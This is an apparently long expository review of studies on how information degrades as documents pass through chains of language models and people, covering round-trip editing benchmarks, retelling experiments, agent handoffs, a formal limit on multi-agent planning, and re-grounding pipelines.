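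where *M* is the model, *s* the original document, *x*→ the instruction to edit it and *x*← the instruction to reverse the edit. The score is the similarity between *s* and *ŝ*. The next pair of edits starts from *ŝ*, so mistakes can accumulate. The main experiment chained ten pairs, or 20 edits.

Laban and colleagues wrote a scoring program for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. General-purpose measures were a poor substitute. GPT-5.4's ratings of the similarity of documents of roughly equal length explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

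The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight of the models. The last column shows the share of runs with at least one severe failure, which the researchers define as a drop of ten points or more in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
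| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The scoring programs weight parts of a document differently, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the document is wrong. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models would probably score higher.

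Most individual runs didn't decay steadily, although the averages suggest steady decay. Severe failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62% of its runs without a severe failure, so its average loss of 19 points came mostly from the other 38%. Someone who checked a few of its finished documents could easily conclude that the process was safe.

Short tests were also misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi was 16 points ahead after twenty.

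#### Which documents suffer most

Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on it after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level on 11 of the 52 kinds of document, more than any other model. More than 80% of all combinations of model and document type had lost at least 20 points by the end.

Laban and colleagues compared broader categories using GPT-5.2 and a single round trip:

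| Category | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 2.7 |
| Code and configuration | 4.4 |
| Creative and media | 5.6 |
| Structured records | 8.5 |
| Everyday documents | 10.1 |

Documents lost slightly less if they had many repeated patterns and slightly more if they were closer to ordinary prose. Document size mattered more over a long chain. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The size comparison used only five kinds of document, all lists of entries that the researchers could shorten without breaking them.

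The main experiment also gave the models irrelevant files on related subjects. Removing these raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to run code and edit files lowered the score to 68.3, even though a program can change one part of a file without touching the rest. However, GPT-5.4 still wrote out files itself in about half of the cases, and the researchers used only a basic set of tools.

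#### Missing content and wrong content

Stronger models also lost more content to corruption than to deletion. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document, such as the entries in a set of accounts, before and after editing. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption of what remained. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude models.

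This method may understate deletion, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged. When the researchers separately labelled individual failures by type, deletion's share varied less, from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o. Both analyses suggest that with better models, a larger share of errors can't be detected from the document's length.

#### Repeating one edit or varying the task

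The rate of loss also depended on the variety of edits. GPT-5.4 averaged 87.1 when it repeated the same edit and its reverse ten times, but 66.9 when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. Results were nearly identical after the first round trip, so the gap developed in later rounds. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model repeating one task settles into a stable cycle, while each new task brings new kinds of error. If so, tests that repeat one translation or rephrasing may underestimate the damage in a workflow whose stages do different things.

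Limited variety in the edits may also help explain why the losses slowed. Each document had only five to ten different edits, so the longer chains mostly repeated old ones. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have scored about 56 after 20 edits and 5 after 100. It scored 71.5 after 20 edits and, in a longer experiment, 58.7 after 100.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools. This is plausible, since a program could confirm that a set of accounts still contains every entry, but the note does not measure how much such checks help.

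### What round trips reveal about one-way chains

In both the translation and the editing experiments, the model ends each cycle by trying to recover the original. This makes long chains easy to score, because nobody has to write the correct answer for every step. If the model succeeds, that is also good evidence that the intermediate text contained the necessary information, since the model had only that text and its general knowledge to work from.

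A high round-trip score isn't good evidence that the intermediate text was useful to a reader. A model could translate "it's raining cats and dogs" into Thai word for word, which might baffle a Thai reader, and still get full marks by translating it back into perfect English. Partial edits cause a similar problem in DELEGATE-52 because they are easier to reverse than complete ones. Laban and colleagues had a model check about 12,000 individual steps, and it judged that 17% carried out only part of the instruction. They therefore think their scores may slightly overstate the models' abilities.

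A round trip can also overstate the loss in a one-way chain. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip, but the score doesn't distinguish mistakes in the edit from mistakes in its reversal. If they all occurred in the reversal, a user who needed only the edited document would have received one without errors.

The larger difficulty is that many steps cannot be reversed. A summary leaves material out on purpose, so no later instruction can recover the full source from it. Laban and colleagues made some edits reversible by having the model keep a separate record, such as a list of the original order of sections. An agent reporting to its manager usually sends only the report, without such a record, so a researcher who wants to measure the loss has to decide in advance which facts the report should contain.

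## How people read retold text and how they retell it themselves

Chains of models often end with a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested what that reader takes away, recruiting about 200 people online for each of their five kinds of material. Each person read either original texts or versions that had gone through 100 hops and a final rewrite for a human, then answered questions about them. Each retold version came from a single chain, so the results describe reactions to seven particular texts, not to retold text in general.

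### Recall of the library story

Readers of the original news story scored 81% on four factual questions, while readers of the retold story scored 42%. The second group's scores varied widely by question.

| Question | Answer in the retold text? | Correct answers from its readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the renovation | Yes | 78% |
| Share of residents in favour | Yes | 88% |
| Number of new jobs | No | 2% |
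| Who called the timeline unrealistic | No | 1% |

When the retold text contained the answer, its readers were right 83% of the time, about as often as readers of the original were across all four questions. So recall dropped because facts were missing, and the remaining ones were no harder to remember. The size of the drop also depends on which questions were asked. The gap would have been much smaller for questions about the vote, the added floor space and the completion date, which the retold text still includes, and larger for questions about the two quotations.

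The readers saw one text from one chain, and it still contained two of the four percentages, including the 62% support. This is how 88% of them could know the share of residents in favour, even though percentages had a half-life of only one to three hops and fewer than a quarter survived to the end. That survival rate is an average over four percentages and a hundred chains. The 62% may have survived in most chains while the other figures nearly always disappeared, or each figure may have survived in a minority of chains and this chain happened to keep the 62%.

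The wrong answers may matter more than the score suggests. On the jobs question, readers could choose "This information was not provided", which was true of the retold text but counted as wrong. Only 2% answered correctly, while random guessing among the four numbers would have been right a quarter of the time, so most readers probably chose "not provided" and knew the figure was missing. For the timeline question, Ghafouri and Ferrara list only three possible answers, all people, and of these the retold text names only the mayor. If readers had no other option, many probably attributed the councilman's criticism to the mayor, who in the original planned to sign the measure.

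Readers noticed that the retold story was thin. Their average rating of whether they had enough information to form an opinion fell from 3.49 to 2.86 on a seven-point scale. Support for the project did not differ significantly between the groups. Readers can tell that a very short text leaves things out, but its length doesn't help them spot errors. None of the four questions tested whether readers believed the story's false suggestion that the library project itself could run 40% over budget.

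### Trust, balance and sincerity

In the other four experiments, participants mainly rated statements about the texts. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Text | Statement | Original | Retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeteners, hedged | The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| | I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 |
| | The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
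| Sweeteners, assertive | The author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| | I trust the information | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| | The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Data privacy | It presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| | I understand this issue well | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| Campus speaker | It presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Job move, flat post | It feels like a genuine expression of feelings | 5.25 | 3.72 |
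| Job move, intense post | It feels like a genuine expression of feelings | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that retelling makes text look more authoritative while removing its substance. The sweetener results support this less strongly than they appear to, because both originals were deliberately written badly and gave readers good reason to distrust them. One hedged repeatedly and called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their benefits "beyond question".

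The same rise in trust also had different causes in the two texts. The assertive text lost its absurd claims, so it deserved more trust. The hedged text gained the "recent research", which readers could not have known the model had invented. Their average willingness to share the hedged text with someone considering sweeteners also rose, from 3.19 to 4.20. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written more moderate versions for their chain experiment but didn't test them on readers. A plainly worded original would have been a better test of whether retelling raises trust in ordinary writing.

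Readers may have rated the retold texts lower for balance without finding them biased. The campus text had shrunk from 273 words to a 33-word list of four considerations, and its average rating of 4.46 is close to the middle of the scale, a natural answer when a text presents no side at all. Support for hosting the speaker barely changed, but readers' confidence in their own position fell from 5.31 to 4.61, which seems a reasonable response to a text that gives no reasons. Readers of the retold text also rated physical safety as more important than readers of the original did, although the retold text gave it no more space than the other three considerations.

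The switch from the writer's own voice to a report about "the user" probably explains some of the loss of sincerity. The prompt may have encouraged this style, because it told the model throughout that its information came from an AI agent.

None of the five experiments includes a comparison with a short summary written in one step. If a 33-word summary written directly from the original got the same ratings, the cause would be brevity, not the hundred retellings.

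### People and ChatGPT retelling the same stories

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares retellings by people and by ChatGPT. Online participants wrote 116 happy or sad stories, mostly of 120 to 160 words, without using words such as "happy" or "sad". Each story then went through three retellings by different people and, separately, three by ChatGPT. Both the people and ChatGPT were asked to remember the story and tell it in their own words.

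ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in its first retelling and made few changes after that. People shortened the stories more gradually and kept adding material. At each step, 55% to 60% of the concepts in a human retelling were absent from the version that person had read. The researchers measured this with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so that replacing a word with a synonym would not count as adding a concept.

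One story is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who aren't interested and say they have work to do. In the human chain, the second reteller added that the grandchild was ill and that the couple argued about politics. The third said the wife preferred to be with her grandson because of these arguments. ChatGPT stayed much closer to the plot, but in its first retelling the neighbours declined to talk "due to work", which presented their excuse as the real reason. The next two retellings kept this mistake.

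People and ChatGPT also chose different words. Negations made up 1.01% of the words in human retellings and 0.47% in ChatGPT's. People used more verbs and adverbs, while ChatGPT used more nouns and adjectives. People were also more likely to keep words that English speakers learn early in childhood, which are easier to recall. ChatGPT showed no such tendency, and the words in its first retelling were, on average, ones people learn later than those in the original story.

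Despite all the invention, human chains preserved the stories' emotional tone, and so did ChatGPT's. Happy stories stayed about as happy and sad ones about as sad. This seems to conflict with Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, where emotions became muted, but those chains were far longer, and their posts expressed feeling through capitals, exclamation marks and emotional words. The stories in this experiment had to convey emotion through events, which plain rewording leaves intact.

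People and ChatGPT received matching instructions but did different tasks. People had to spend at least 40 seconds reading the story and then retell it from memory on a new page, while ChatGPT could consult the full text as it wrote. Some of the human changes must therefore be memory errors. Some people also wrote poorly. The first human version of the old man's story is so garbled that the next person had to guess at its meaning, and the political arguments between the couple may have entered the story at that point. Text length also complicates the comparison, because ChatGPT's first version was already short and left less to remove later.

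### Expectation and selection in human chains

Human chains drift partly because people hear what they expect to hear. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran a large online game of telephone in which each participant listened to a sentence and repeated it aloud for the next. They give an example of how expectation can override sound. Suppose someone hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" perfectly (a likelihood of 1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8), but "pear" is far more probable in that sentence (0.9 against 0.1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker said "pear" is

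(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

The listener therefore passes on "pear", which is usually correct. But if the speaker did buy a bear, the chain loses the one surprising fact in the sentence.

Meylan and colleagues tested what kind of expectations shaped the participants' changes by comparing those changes with the predictions of several statistical language models, all much simpler than today's chatbots. Models that represented the structure of the sentence so far abstractly, for example as phrases, predicted the changes best. This result and an analysis of which individual words were lost or changed both suggest that listeners rely on more than how common a word is and which few words came just before it.

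As in Griffiths and Kalish's theory, a language model's expectations can change what it passes on, but they do so by affecting which details it selects and how it rewords them. The model receives the written word "bear" exactly, so it has no noisy sound to interpret. This is one reason a model can copy almost perfectly when told to, while a person in a noisy spoken chain may change a word without meaning to.

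*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reviews studies of what people keep when they retell stories. People kept social information better than other facts, and kept more of a story's statements when the story was strongly emotional. What they kept also depended on their culture. In one study, Americans retold disgusting stories most faithfully, while Indians retold happy ones most faithfully. In Bartlett's best-known example, English participants retold a Native American legend about ghosts, and one of them turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the legend had reached a conventional form, later retellers changed little.

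The finding about disgust may not conflict with Ghafouri and Ferrara's, in which almost all disgusted posts ended up with another main emotion, because the two experiments measured different things. The human study counted how many statements survived in disgusting stories, while the model judge in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment chose an emotional label. A retelling that kept every disgusting event but dropped every expression of disgust would score well on the first measure and possibly badly on the second.

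### Chains that mix people and models

In many workplaces, a person summarises a document and a model then polishes the summary, or the reverse. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 700 five-step chains for studying such combinations. The chains start from more than 200 source paragraphs and come in four types: people only, language models only, people and models together, and several different models.

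Acharjee and colleagues introduce three measures. The Information Degradation Rate tracks how far the meaning drifts from the source. Meaning Preservation Entropy tracks uncertainty in the factual content. The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index tracks how hallucinations, or made-up statements, accumulate along the chain. Together they cover more than a survival count, since a chain could stay on topic while accumulating made-up statements.

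Their main finding is that the order of people and models matters. When a model refined a person's summary, the final text tended to preserve the meaning well. The researchers take this as a sign that models can improve on human summaries. Since a model given only the summary can't recover what the person left out, the result supports using models to edit human summaries more than using them to restore missing information.

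### Which distortions belong to models

People and language models both lose detail when they retell a text. Allport and Postman's volunteers lost it faster than Gemini did, but they worked from memory, while Gemini had each text in full and was free to leave things out. People and models also share the content preferences that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested.

People and models both often change how certain a claim sounds when they retell it. In Belem and colleagues' comparison, most models made more of these changes than journalists did. In Peters and Chin-Yee's, models drew broad conclusions more often than medical experts did. Neither comparison involved chains of retellings.

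People seem more likely than models to keep inventing material as they retell a story, at least when they work from memory. ChatGPT shortened a story once and then barely changed it. That pattern may be more typical of models, but the evidence comes from one early chatbot and only three retellings, and other models kept drifting over longer chains.

The distortions most likely to be specific to models are turning opinions into numbered frameworks and turning personal feelings into reports about "the user". But people in these experiments didn't retell the privacy debate or the Seattle posts, so they and the models had different texts and different instructions. A fair test would give people and models the same documents, keep the text in view while they write, and set the same length limit. If people told to "share the important parts" also produced numbered frameworks, the instruction would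 be a better explanation than the model.

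## Agents passing on task information: copying compared with transforming

The instruction may also explain what goes wrong when agents hand work to one another. Zeng told every model in a chain to pass on everything, and a strong model lost almost nothing over six hops. In other experiments, each model had to analyse a problem, list its quantities or work out part of the answer for the next model, and accuracy fell by as much as 68 percentage points. Zeng suggests that information collapses in a chain only if the model is weak or its task is to change the content.

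### Copying a brief over six hops

Zeng's briefs concerned software migrations, technical incidents and logistics, and each was built from twelve invented facts. Every model in a chain had to write out the whole brief again in the same assigned format.

The strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, still conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops in all five formats. The weak model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters), ended with recall between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. On the same briefs, it finished 18 to 37 percentage points below the strong model.

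The weak model lost some facts at the first hop, when it converted the prose brief into the required format, and others at later hops, when it rewrote messages already in that format. The share of losses at each stage differed by format.

| Format | Recall after hop 1 | Recall after hop 6 | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number | 96.2% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
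| JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| One line per fact, with labels the model chose itself | 76.5% | 62.3% | 14.2 |

Zeng suggests that JSON drifted slowly because its fixed headings give each fact a stable place. The model's familiarity with JSON from training could also be the reason, since no other format had fixed headings. The slow drift is unlikely to be due to the first hop removing the facts that were hardest to keep, because the format with self-chosen labels lost about as much at that hop and then drifted three times as far.

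With the strong model, nearly all of the small loss came at the first hop. The format with self-chosen labels, for example, lost 2.7 points there and nothing afterwards. Only prose without any special instruction kept losing points, dropping 0.4 between the first hop and the sixth. At that rate it would lose about 8 points over a hundred hops, so a nearly perfect result after six hops may not hold in a much longer chain.

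Agents usually have work to do besides passing messages on. In a further test, the strong model first had to say which part of the brief was most urgent and why, and a program removed this analysis before forwarding the brief. The model wrote 24% to 53% more, but its recall changed by less than two points. Analyzing the brief did not noticeably reduce recall as long as the model still had to reissue all of it. Zeng didn't repeat this test with the weak model, which had much more room to get worse.

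### Faithful copying also preserves errors

To see what happens to a mistake, Zeng ran chains of the weak model for three hops and then replaced the name of the person in charge with another plausible name. In one brief, "Felix Okafor" became "Hassan Petrov". The chains then continued for three more hops in two versions, one with the replacement and one without. In 36 of the 200 chains, the right name had already disappeared, so there was nothing to replace.

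The wrong name survived all three remaining hops in 83% to 100% of the other chains, depending on the format. The right name survived in 86% to 100% of the matching chains without the replacement. The weak model therefore copied the wrong name about as reliably as the right one.

No model could have corrected this error from the message alone, because nothing else in the brief indicated who was in charge. The test doesn't show what happens to an error that the rest of the message contradicts, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

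The wrong name had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts, although for unrestricted prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points. A name is an easy case because no other fact depends on it. A wrong start date could cause further errors if a later agent used it to calculate deadlines.

Ordinary software checks would miss this kind of error. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that communication networks use checksums and retransmission to make sure a message arrives intact, but a message between agents can arrive intact and still contain stale or incorrect information. "Hassan Petrov" is a valid entry in a name field, so a receiver would have to compare the message with something outside it to catch the mistake.

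### A formal limit on delegation

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit on what a team of agents can achieve by passing messages. Let *X* be all the evidence that enters the system from outside. Let *V*(*X*) be the lowest average loss that any decision-maker could achieve from that evidence, where the loss measures how bad a decision turns out to be. Then

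average loss of the team ≥ *V*(*X*)

The team's final decision depends only on *X* and on random choices made along the way. A single decision-maker with *X* could imitate the whole team, including its random choices, so the team can't do better than the best single decision-maker.

The proof assumes that messages never loop back and that the random choices carry no information about the right answer beyond what is in *X*. Any new evidence that a later stage obtains, such as a search result, has to count as part of *X*, and so should knowledge that one model has and another lacks.

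The comparison is with an ideal decision-maker, so the theorem doesn't imply that one call to a real model beats several. A real model might make an arithmetic mistake that a second model catches. A revised version of the paper makes this explicit by splitting the risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

risk = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

Here *H* is the information available at some stage, *V*(*H*) is the lowest risk possible with that information, and *e*(*H*) is the extra risk from using it badly. A reviewer who rereads the same reports can reduce only *e*(*H*), while one who goes back to the source can also reduce *V*(*H*).

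For a chain, Ao and colleagues also show how the cost of each hop adds up. Suppose the last agent gives a probability for each possible answer and the score is logarithmic loss, which penalises low probabilities on the right answer. If *Y* is the right answer and *M*₀, *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ are the successive messages, the least the chain can add to the average loss is

MI(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + MI(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + MI(*Y*; *M*ₙ₋₁ | *M*ₙ)

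Each term is the information about the answer lost between one message and the next. The data processing inequality ensures that no term is negative. In the earlier example of an invoice whose status has a 10% chance of flipping at each hop, the first hop loses 0.47 bits and the second loses 0.21. Because hops can lose different amounts, one careless summary can lose more information than ten careful copies, and the number of hops alone doesn't determine the total loss.

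Nor does the length of a report determine its value. The revised paper describes a service centre with twelve appointments and enough staff for eleven, where an outside provider may be able to take one of them. A specialist who has the provider records for an appointment can answer one yes-or-no question for the coordinator:

- Is this particular provider available? A "yes" completes the plan, but a "no" leaves open whether another provider could help.
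- Is any provider available? A "yes" tells the coordinator which record to open, and a "no" means there is no need to open it.

Both reports are accurate and one bit long. The first is more useful to a coordinator who has to decide immediately, while the second can save time for a coordinator able to look things up.

### The fall from 90.7% to 22.5%

Zeng cites an experiment in the original version of the paper as a fall in accuracy from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and these figures are correct. Ao and colleagues used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. Chains of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%.

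The first handoff accounted for 49.5 of the 68.2 points lost, and the prompts may explain why. In the three-agent chain, the first agent read the question and its options, then wrote two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant. It was told not to answer the question. The second agent had to reason through the options using only this analysis, and the third had to pick a letter from the second agent's message.

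The first prompt contained no instruction to pass on the question or the options. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and option C is Canberra. The first agent might write that the question tests knowledge of national capitals and that people often confuse Australia's largest city with its capital. The next agent could work out that the answer is Canberra but wouldn't know that Canberra is option C. If none of the options reach the last agent, it can only guess a letter and will be right 25% of the time, which is close to the five-agent chain's score.

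In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) left MMLU out of their main results because the condensed message in their pipelines dropped the answer options, and the scoring program could find an answer in only 29.5% of the final outputs.

The problem persisted with a better reasoning model. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length, scored 89.9% alone but 37.0% in a chain of three.

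In another version of the chain, agents passed on a probability for each of the four options instead of prose. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents scored 75.2% this way and 58.1% with prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the format, but the task had changed too. An agent that gives option C a probability of 0.8 has effectively answered the question, which agents in the prose version were not allowed to do. Later agents only had to preserve four numbers, so their task was much closer to copying.

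A useful control would have the first agent pass on the full question and options along with its analysis. None of the paper's nine conditions does this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of withholding the question from later agents than of the effect of the number of agents.

### A list that drops the relationships

Bu and colleagues separated these effects by running the same pipeline in two ways. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, each stage also saw the original problem. The models, stages and stage prompts were otherwise identical. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy:

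tax = accuracy with re-grounding − accuracy without it

The study tested 21 openly available models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two sets of 200 mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. The first of the main pipeline's four stages listed "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The largest drop in accuracy from re-grounding to the strict pipeline was 40.5 points, for Google's Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline, 55.5% with re-grounding and 79.5% in a single call. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline, 17 were clearly less accurate without re-grounding on MATH-500, and 16 were on GSM-Hard.

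An invented example shows how an accurate list can make a problem unsolvable:

> A bakery sold 48 loaves on Monday, 12 more than on Tuesday. How many did it sell over the two days?

The bakery sold 36 loaves on Tuesday, so the answer is 84. A stage that lists the quantities might write "48 loaves; 12 loaves; find the total for two days". Every entry is correct, but the next stage can't tell what the 12 refers to:

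| What the 12 might mean | Tuesday's sales | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's sales were 12 higher than Tuesday's | 36 | 84 |
| Monday's sales were 12 lower than Tuesday's | 60 | 108 |
| Tuesday's sales were 12 | 12 | 60 |

The next stage will probably add the two numbers and report 60. Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because the list fits all three problems equally well.

Bu and colleagues remedied the loss in a three-stage pipeline by asking the first stage for the missing relationships. They varied whether that stage also had to keep "every relationship stated between them" and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table shows how many points of accuracy Gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 in each case.

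| First stage's instruction | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Keep quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Adding the phrase about relationships to the list instruction reduced the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. It also reduced the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

The mathematical vocabulary of the prompts also caused part of the performance loss. When the researchers reworded the three-stage pipeline without it, the loss with a quantities-only list fell by 11.5 to 35 points for the seven models that had shown one. In a four-stage pipeline, Gemma-3-12B's loss remained after similar rewording.

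#### What the receiver may work out again

Some receivers had to output only an expression to calculate, while others could reason step by step first. Forbidding this reasoning raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each set of problems. A receiver that can reason may notice that "48 loaves; 12 loaves" is incomplete and make a sensible guess.

However, a stage that is free to reason can still lose accuracy when it receives a condensed message. Bu and colleagues had committed to the opposite prediction before running two new pipelines. It failed in one of them, where showing such a stage the original problem raised accuracy by 3.5 to 46 points across four models. That stage did most of the solving, which may be why it had the most to gain from the missing information.

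#### Where to show the problem again

If a system can show the original problem to only one later stage, the stage right after a damaging summary can be a better choice than the earliest one. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the damaging summary came between the second and third stages. Re-grounding the third stage, by showing it the original problem, worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both sets of problems. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 points from re-grounding every later stage. Re-grounding the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

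This makes sense because the second stage still had most of the information it needed. Showing it the problem again did nothing to stop its own summary from leaving things out.

The benefit came from the content of the problem, not from a longer prompt. When the researchers replaced nearly all of the problem's words with blanks on GSM-Hard, none of the three tested models improved, even though the blanks still added at least 60% of the extra text.

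#### How far the results extend

Newer models also lost accuracy in the strict pipeline. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call, 45.0% in the strict pipeline and 82.0% with re-grounding. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5 percentage points in the strict pipeline, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B lost 10.0.

Even with re-grounding, the pipeline usually did worse than a single call. Where a single call outscored the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap. In the main four-stage pipeline, the re-grounded version beat a single call in 17 of 104 tests.

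Mathematics problems may exaggerate the loss, since one missing relationship can make the answer impossible to find. The researchers had clean results for only one other kind of task, a letter puzzle. The loss was smaller on the puzzle in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. The researchers also cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which moving each sub-question to a separate context reduced accuracy by only 3.8 points.

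### Recovering from a fault at the first stage

The pipelines in *The Decomposition Tax* lost accuracy without any deliberate error. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors in a companion study, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Their four-stage pipeline extracted the information, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. They inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong final answer into the first stage's output, then varied how many of the three later stages could see the original problem.

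"Re-derivability" is the extent to which a stage can reconstruct the information it needs from the original problem. The table shows accuracy in percent on 120 GSM-Hard problems. "Re-grounded" means that all three later stages saw the original problem.

| Model | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Re-grounded, fault | Re-grounded, no fault | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
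| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 51.7 |

Re-grounding raised accuracy after a fault by 23 to 39 points. For Qwen3-14B, some of that gain came from repairing the pipeline's ordinary losses, since re-grounding helped even without a fault. Phi-4 is the clearest case of recovery from the fault itself, because re-grounding didn't improve its accuracy when there was no fault.

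Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, this alone raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3%. Showing it to the next stage as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including the last stage made no further difference. Bu and colleagues conclude that the later stages add nothing, but they compare each result with a no-fault pipeline that was also improving. In absolute terms, the second stage after the fault still added nearly seven percentage points.

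The Qwen3 models and Phi-4 recovered only part of the accuracy they lost, even when every later stage could read the problem. One reason may be that these stages still received the faulty message. When the researchers replaced that message with meaningless text of the same length, Phi-4's accuracy rose by 24 points. But Qwen3-14B's fell by 19 points, which suggests it was still getting useful information from the rest of the message.

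Seeing the original problem doesn't guarantee recovery in other kinds of task either. Phi-4 solved every logic and grid-navigation problem when there was no fault. After a fault, re-grounding raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 92.5% on logic but only from 3.3% to 5.8% on navigation. The model had the original problem in both tasks, so recovery must also depend on whether it uses the problem to check or redo the earlier work.

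#### Reviewers and message histories

Adding a reviewer helped only if the reviewer could see the original problem. After a fault, pipelines with such a reviewer scored 36 to 61 points higher than pipelines whose reviewer saw only the agents' work. For both Qwen3 models, a reviewer that couldn't see the problem didn't change the correctness of any answer. This fits the formal limit, since rereading a message can't recover information the message lacks.

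An uninformed reviewer could also do damage. In pipelines without a fault, it lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13.

Bu and colleagues found that showing later stages the original problem again (re-grounding) improved accuracy after a fault, even when every stage already had the outputs of all earlier stages. Once all the later stages could see the problem, adding those earlier outputs made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. The fault was in the first stage's output, so passing on the earlier outputs also passed on the fault.

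These pipelines are stricter than many real systems. The researchers note that none of the widely used agent frameworks limits each stage to the previous stage's message by default, and some carry the original task throughout.

### Does collapse require a weak model or a changed message?

Zeng's experiment directly supports part of the claim. When the task was to copy, the strong model lost almost no information, while the weak model lost a great deal. The experiment used only one main model of each kind, and the two differed in size, training and compression, so any of these could explain the gap. A partial repeat with a second strong model gave similar results.

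A weak model can lead to collapse, but it does not always do so. When the temperature was near zero, the small Llama model that Mohamed and colleagues used for repeated translation stopped losing facts after two round trips.

The pipeline results support the idea that a capable model can lose a lot when it has to change the content. O4-mini and Gemma-4-12B both did well on the full problem but much worse in a chain. The strongest evidence comes from comparing different instructions for Gemma-3-12B. It solved the same problems in the same number of stages each time, but the chain lowered its score by between 4.5 and 36.5 points, depending on what the first stage had to write.

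An agent can change content by selecting part of it or by reorganising all of it. An agent that lists quantities leaves out relationships because nobody asked for them, so a better instruction can prevent much of the loss. An agent that reorganises a set of accounts is supposed to keep everything. Laban and colleagues tested this second kind of task in their editing experiments, and the three best models still lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits, so telling an agent to keep everything doesn't reliably prevent loss when the transformation is demanding.

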